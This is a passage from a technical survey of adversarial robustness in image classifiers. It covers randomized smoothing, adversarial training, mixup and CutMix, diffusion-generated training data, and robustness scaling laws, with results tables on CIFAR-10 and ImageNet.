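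Smoothing also compared well with other certified defences. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues tested it against small residual networks that Wong and colleagues had trained in 2018 to be certifiable. Smoothing did better at all but the smallest radii when its base classifier had the same small architecture, and at every radius when it had a larger one. Its ImageNet results still look strong compared with those of later networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant. At an l2 budget of 1, smoothing had a certified accuracy of 37% in 2019, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt in 2026. However, LipNeXt's certificate involves no sampling error, and the smoothing figure comes from only 500 images.

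### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Gaussian augmentation trains the base classifier on random copies of clean images, but an attacker will choose an image whose noisy copies are hard to classify. Salman and colleagues therefore trained on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier. Their attack, SmoothAdv, looks for an image x′ within an l2 budget of x that maximises

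−log( average over z of F(x′ + z)_y ),

where F(·)_y is the base classifier's probability for the correct label y.

The position of the logarithm affects which image an attack produces. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that averages the loss over noisy copies, which puts the logarithm inside the average, and found it ineffective. Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies. At one candidate image, the correct label has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.10, so the average loss is 1.16. At another, both probabilities are 0.45 and the average loss is 0.80. Maximizing the average loss leads to the first candidate, where the correct label's average probability is 0.545 and it is still the more likely class. SmoothAdv puts the logarithm outside the average, which leads to the second candidate, where the average probability is 0.45 and the other class is more likely.

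For each training image, Salman and colleagues drew between one and eight noise patterns and took up to ten attack steps, using the same patterns at every step to estimate the gradient. They then added these patterns to the finished adversarial example and trained the base classifier on the noisy copies with the original label, so each image received both forms of augmentation. At prediction time, they used Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure unchanged.

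| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 | l2 0.25 | l2 0.5 | l2 1.0 | l2 1.5 | l2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2.0. The extra data for CIFAR-10 consisted of 500,000 unlabelled images and, for pre-training, reduced ImageNet images. This data helped at small radii but made almost no difference at large ones.

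Each figure in the table is the best result at that radius among several models. Salman and colleagues searched far more settings than Cohen and colleagues, which slightly favours SmoothAdv. That advantage is unlikely to explain gains of 11 to 16 percentage points on 10,000 images, and SmoothAdv also did better when they compared models with the same noise level. The certified accuracy of their CIFAR-10 models was even higher than the accuracy that Cohen and colleagues' models kept under attack, so the new models were more robust, not just easier to certify.

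Ordinary PGD training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv, even when Salman and colleagues added noise to the adversarial examples. PGD looks for a single point that the base classifier misclassifies, which may have little effect on the smoothed classifier's vote. SmoothAdv requires the extra computation usual in adversarial training, and it sometimes lowered clean accuracy slightly.

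### The cost of sampling

Randomized smoothing needs about 100,000 forward passes to certify an image, while a Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one. With one graphics card, smoothing took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that rate, certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take over 40 hours.

Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. The smoothed classifier was correct on 65% of the images and abstained on 12%, usually because the vote was too close. It would have misclassified most of the images it abstained on. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

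An attacker can also make the classifier abstain. A certificate guarantees that the correct label stays ahead within the radius, but not by how much. An attacker can therefore move an image until the vote is almost tied, so that the classifier often abstains even though the same label still leads. Cohen and colleagues note that a stricter certificate could require a minimum lead.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. For each image, the sampling has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, so a developer who tests 10,000 images should expect no more than ten false certificates. When Cohen and colleagues corrected their ImageNet results for this possibility, certified accuracy hardly changed. Making errors rarer requires more samples or smaller radii. According to Brau and colleagues, the main obstacles to using smoothing in practice are the computation it requires and its probabilistic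 guarantee.

### Certificates for l-infinity changes

Smoothing with Gaussian noise naturally gives guarantees in l2 distance. An l-infinity change of ε to an image with d pixel values can have an l2 length of up to ε√d, so a certified l2 radius of R guarantees robustness only to l-infinity changes of up to R/√d. The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph.

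| l-infinity budget | l2 radius needed, CIFAR-10 | l2 radius needed, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |

The conversion works surprisingly well at small budgets. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, while a method designed for l-infinity changes, which tracks the range of each layer's outputs, certified 50.0%. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues certified 38.2% at 1/255.

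The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is much harder to certify. Their best models had a certified accuracy of 25% at an l2 radius of 1.75, which covers that budget, while the student network of Melis and colleagues reached 35.84% at 8/255. On ImageNet, the corresponding radius of 12.17 would need noise with σ of at least 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if every noisy copy got the same label. Lecuyer and colleagues had already found their own l-infinity bounds too loose for a practical defence.

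A higher resolution does not always weaken the l-infinity certificate. If an image's width and height double, averaging each block of four pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. The base classifier can therefore handle twice as much noise, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the certified l2 radius doubles. Since √d also doubles, the l-infinity radius stays the same. The proof assumes that the larger image keeps its class after averaging, which is reasonable for a photograph but not for a task that depends on fine detail.

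### Denoising with diffusion models

A developer can also remove the noise before classification. In 2020, Salman and other colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, whose base classifier is

f(x + z) = classifier( denoiser(x + z) ).

The denoised images look much like ordinary ones, so the developer can use an existing classifier instead of training one on noisy images. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders had failed as a defence because attackers could target the autoencoder and classifier together. Here the certificate covers both the denoiser and the classifier, because the radius formula holds for any base classifier. A poor denoiser reduces the vote share and therefore the radius, but it cannot make the certificate false.

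Diffusion models are a natural choice of denoiser because they learn to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. They generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that ready-made diffusion models and classifiers could achieve state-of-the-art certified robustness. Later researchers used several denoising steps instead of one, with the same guarantee.

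A diffusion model denoises an image by estimating the noise and subtracting it, so any error in the estimate leaves the image slightly different from those in the classifier's training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) identifies this mismatch as a cause of lower accuracy and trains the classifier to withstand it, using an adversarial objective based on the added noise. The paper reports the best certified accuracy so far under the l2 norm on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As with SmoothAdv, adversarial training improves the base classifier, but the proof of robustness relies on the noise added at prediction time.

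*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to differential privacy to certify a denoising process that adapts to the input. It also notes that smoothing still certifies robustness only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Even with better denoisers, sampling still takes a lot of computation, because every noisy copy has to pass through the diffusion model as well as the classifier, and each extra denoising step adds another pass.

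## Mixed and generated images as training data

Diffusion models can also supply new training images. Robust training seems to need far more images than ordinary training, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. Researchers first enlarged such datasets by mixing pairs of training images, and later added millions of generated ones. Mixing alone gives almost no protection against multi-step attacks, but both approaches can improve adversarial training considerably. Generated images also help networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

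### Mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on weighted averages of two randomly chosen images and of their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

Before mixing, each label is a list of class probabilities, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With λ = 0.7, mixing a cat image with a dog image gives a picture like a double exposure, labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. The developer draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α is 1, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. When α is close to zero, λ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and mixup is almost the same as ordinary training.

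Mixup blends the labels as well as the images, whereas other forms of augmentation keep the original label. In tests with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, blending both reduced clean error from 5.2% with ordinary training to 4.2%. When Zhang, Cisse and colleagues mixed the images but gave each mixture the label of the closer image, the error was again 5.2%.

Mixing the labels also encourages smoothness, because the loss is lowest when the prediction changes steadily between the two images. If the images are an l2 distance of 10 apart, the probability of the first label should fall by 0.1 per unit of distance, and the predicted class should change only at the halfway point. Mixup made gradients smaller between pairs of training images. But an attacker can choose any direction, and the most harmful one is unlikely to point towards another photograph.

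The researchers attacked 101-layer networks on ImageNet, allowing changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. The iterative attack took ten FGSM steps. They made the examples for the transferred attacks on a separate network with ordinary training.

| Attack | Error, ordinary training | Error, mixup |
|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| White-box iterative | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Transferred FGSM | 57.0% | 46.0% |
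| Transferred iterative | 57.3% | 40.9% |

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues describe the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust to white-box FGSM than the ordinary network, which is the ratio of their accuracies (24.8% and 9.3%). But a ten-step attack fooled both networks on nearly every image. Attacks transferred from an ordinary network probably overstate mixup's robustness, since adversarial examples tend to work better on networks trained in the same way as the one they came from.

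*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) offers a theoretical explanation for this pattern. It proves that minimising an approximation of the mixup loss also minimises an upper bound on a second-order approximation of an adversarial loss. The second-order approximation, like the gradient and curvature penalties, describes the loss only near each image. According to the paper, mixup should therefore help against small, mostly single-step attacks. The paper leaves open whether mixup combined with adversarial training would resist multi-step attacks.

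### CutMix and weight averaging

Early attempts to combine data augmentation with adversarial training were disappointing. Rice and colleagues found that neither mixup nor cutout improved on early stopping, and two other groups also failed to gain robustness from stronger augmentation. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) showed that augmentation did improve robustness when combined with weight averaging.

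Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights θ′ alongside the weights θ that training updates. After each step, it sets

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ,

and the developer uses θ′ for predictions. With τ = 0.999, the average mainly reflects the last 1,000 or so steps, which is about ten passes through CIFAR-10 at the batch size of 512 that Rebuffi and colleagues used.

Averaging the weights of recent versions of the network acts somewhat like taking a vote among them. This works best if the versions are equally robust but make different mistakes. With only random crops, robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, and including them makes the averaged network less robust. Some stronger augmentations prevent this decline without raising peak robustness, so their benefit appears only when the developer averages the weights.

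CutMix was the most successful augmentation. It replaces a rectangle in one image with the same region of another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, so the label becomes 75% the first class and 25% the second. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a 28-layer wide residual network with TRADES, which penalises changes in the prediction, so their results reflect both the penalty and the augmentation. The attack combined parts of AutoAttack with a multi-targeted attack, and its perturbation budget was 8/255.

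| Augmentation | Robust accuracy, no averaging | Robust accuracy, averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Random crops | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

CutMix was slightly worse than random crops without averaging, but three points better with it. The three-point gain is much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of less than 0.4 points over ten runs of each method.

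Rebuffi and colleagues also tested the explanation by comparing three versions of the network from a single CutMix run, all with about the same robust accuracy. On the 10,000 test images, each version made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Averaging over more steps always helped with CutMix, but with random crops the best average covered only about 130 steps, presumably because longer averages included too many overfitted versions.

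Mixup with weight averaging improved robust accuracy by only 0.9 points over random crops. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending two images destroys fine detail that robust networks need, while CutMix preserves it within each patch. Mixup worked best at α = 0.2, where most mixtures are close to one of the two original images. Augmentation policies tuned for ordinary classification, such as AutoAugment, raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

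CutMix raised robust accuracy for networks of every size tested. An 18-layer residual network gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy but lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy. The largest network, with 267 million weights, improved on both measures and reached 60.1% robust accuracy. On SVHN, the gain was only half a point. Rebuffi and colleagues had expected a smaller gain there because the images often contain several digits.

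### Generated images

CutMix still builds every picture from training images. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of their work, Rebuffi and colleagues measured how much variety different methods add. For each of 10,000 images per source, they found the most similar image among the training images, the test images and the rest of the sample. Ideally, new images would be as close to test images as to training images.

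| Source | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 95.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| CutMix | 84.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| BigGAN | 11.5% | 10.5% | 78.0% |
| DDPM | 21.8% | 20.2% | 58.1% |
| Extra photographs | 30.1% | 29.2% | 40.7% |

The image generators BigGAN and DDPM (a diffusion model) were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. BigGAN's images mostly resembled one another, which suggests that they were repetitive or unlike real photographs. DDPM came closest to the extra photographs, which were taken from the large 80 Million Tiny Images collection.

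The effect on robustness followed the same order. Adding one million DDPM images raised the 28-layer network's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 60.7%, while adding the same number of BigGAN images raised it by only 1.6 points. Training on the DDPM images alone worked better than training on the 50,000 originals alone.

A generator can improve a network's robustness even when it was trained on no photographs beyond the network's own training set. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that its images fill the gaps between the training images, where adversarial training protects a network poorly. The images don't have to be realistic to have some effect. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) found that even random images sampled from a Gaussian distribution improved robustness.

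As the amount of data grows, CutMix contributes less. The next table gives robust accuracy for the two network sizes, all with weight averaging.

| Training images | 28 layers, crops | 28 layers, CutMix | 70 layers, crops | 70 layers, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 54.4% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| With 1 million generated | 60.7% | 60.7% | 63.6% | 64.2% |
| With 500,000 extra photographs | 63.1% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 66.6% |

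On CIFAR-10 alone, CutMix added about three points to either network. With extra images, it added less than one point to the larger network, and it made the smaller one worse when the extra images were real. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the smaller network lacks the capacity to use so much varied data. The real images also helped more than the generated ones, even when there were twice as many generated images, so generated data was not yet a full substitute.

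### Better generators and more images

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then combined images from three strong generators. The table shows the best CIFAR-10 result from each step, at a budget of 8/255 and without extra photographs.

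| Work | Generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | None | 87.3% | 60.1% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix and DDPM | 1 million | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The quality of the images seems to matter at least as much as their number. Wang and colleagues used half as many images as Gowal and colleagues and achieved a robust accuracy more than four points higher, although longer training and larger batches also helped. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 73.7% under AutoAttack, the highest yet at this budget. They trained their network on 500 million samples, including repeats. Its robustness, like that of the earlier networks of Rebuffi and colleagues, came from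 combining generated images, adversarial examples made from them, the TRADES penalty and weight averaging.

Part of the last gain came from training a smaller network on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues used about as much computation for training as Wang and colleagues, but their network had 79 million weights instead of 267 million. It reached 71.6%, almost a point higher.

### Scaling laws and the 90% ceiling

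To predict how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on datasets of up to 100 million generated images. They fitted the TRADES loss on attacked test images with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain however large the network and dataset became. For images that match the real distribution perfectly, they estimated A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. They converted loss to robust accuracy with a straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496L. At L = 0.48, this gives just under 90%, which is the ceiling they report.

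Because the exponents are small, returns diminish quickly. Halving the second term takes about 20 times as many images. For a network of fixed size, going from 100 million perfect images to one billion would add about 4.4 points of robust accuracy. The next two tenfold increases would add 2.6 and 1.5 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the quality of generated images with FID, a score for how far the images as a whole differ from real ones, where zero is perfect. Even with one of the best generators they tested, which had an FID of 1.76, E rises to about 0.56 and, by the same conversion, the ceiling falls to about 84%. Beyond some point, then, a better generator helps more than extra images from the same one.

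They put human performance at about 90% on images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They estimate that matching it would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. Their best network took a little over 10^21, about a billion times fewer. If the formula holds at that scale, the most efficient way to use 10^30 operations would be to train a network of around 3 trillion weights on some 45 trillion images.

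An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude can easily be wrong. A second formula, which fits the same experiments about as well, puts E at 0.52 and the ceiling near 87%. Both formulas describe one type of network and one training method, and the comparison with Wang and colleagues shows that better choices can save much computation. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow progress from adding data alone than for a ceiling at exactly 90%.

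### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some of the remaining errors occurred because the attack had changed images so much that their original labels no longer fitted. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without any attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled the altered versions. The team called an image invalid unless at least two of the four labellers, or one highly confident person, gave the original label.

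By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced an image that looked like something else, such as a different animal. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

This challenges the standard budget's assumption that a change of 8/255 does not change the true label. The problem was less visible with weaker networks because an attacker could fool them with meaningless patterns. To fool a robust network, an attacker more often has to change what the picture shows.

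If people also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the ceiling from the scaling law. The match is suggestive, but the figure is an upper estimate for three people who all worked on the study. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people. Some of the images were hard even before they were altered. The participants scored about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions but still mislabelled some of them.

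Even so, invalid images can explain only part of the gap. The network still misclassified 1,902 images that passed the validity test, so there is room to improve without redefining the benchmark.

### Generated images in certified training

Extra images can also help a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant learn larger margins on new inputs. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) tested certified training with one, five and ten million of the EDM images that Wang and colleagues had used. In a preliminary experiment, the best mixture was 30% real and 70% generated images, which Wang and colleagues had also used for adversarial training.

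Trained only on CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt had lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at the two larger perturbation budgets. Hu and colleagues more than made up the difference by adding generated images.

| CIFAR-10 network | Generated images | Clean | l2 36/255 | l2 72/255 | l2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68M weights | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet, 68M | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
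| LipNeXt, 64M | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256M | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 256M | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512M | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

For both BRONet and the 256-million-weight LipNeXt, generated images raised certified accuracy by 6 to 8 points at the smallest budget and by about 12 at the largest. Quadrupling the size of LipNeXt raised certified accuracy by less. Generated images also narrowed the difference between the two architectures. With them, BRONet is within one point of a LipNeXt almost four times its size at every budget.

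Larger networks still improved accuracy somewhat once the data was available. Doubling LipNeXt to 512 million weights raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Certified accuracy rose by 2.5 points at the smallest budget and by less than one point at the other two.

On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million real training images, generated data raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%. This gain of 3.1 points is less than half the 7.7-point gain on CIFAR-10. The difference is consistent with generated images mainly making up for a shortage of real ones, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.
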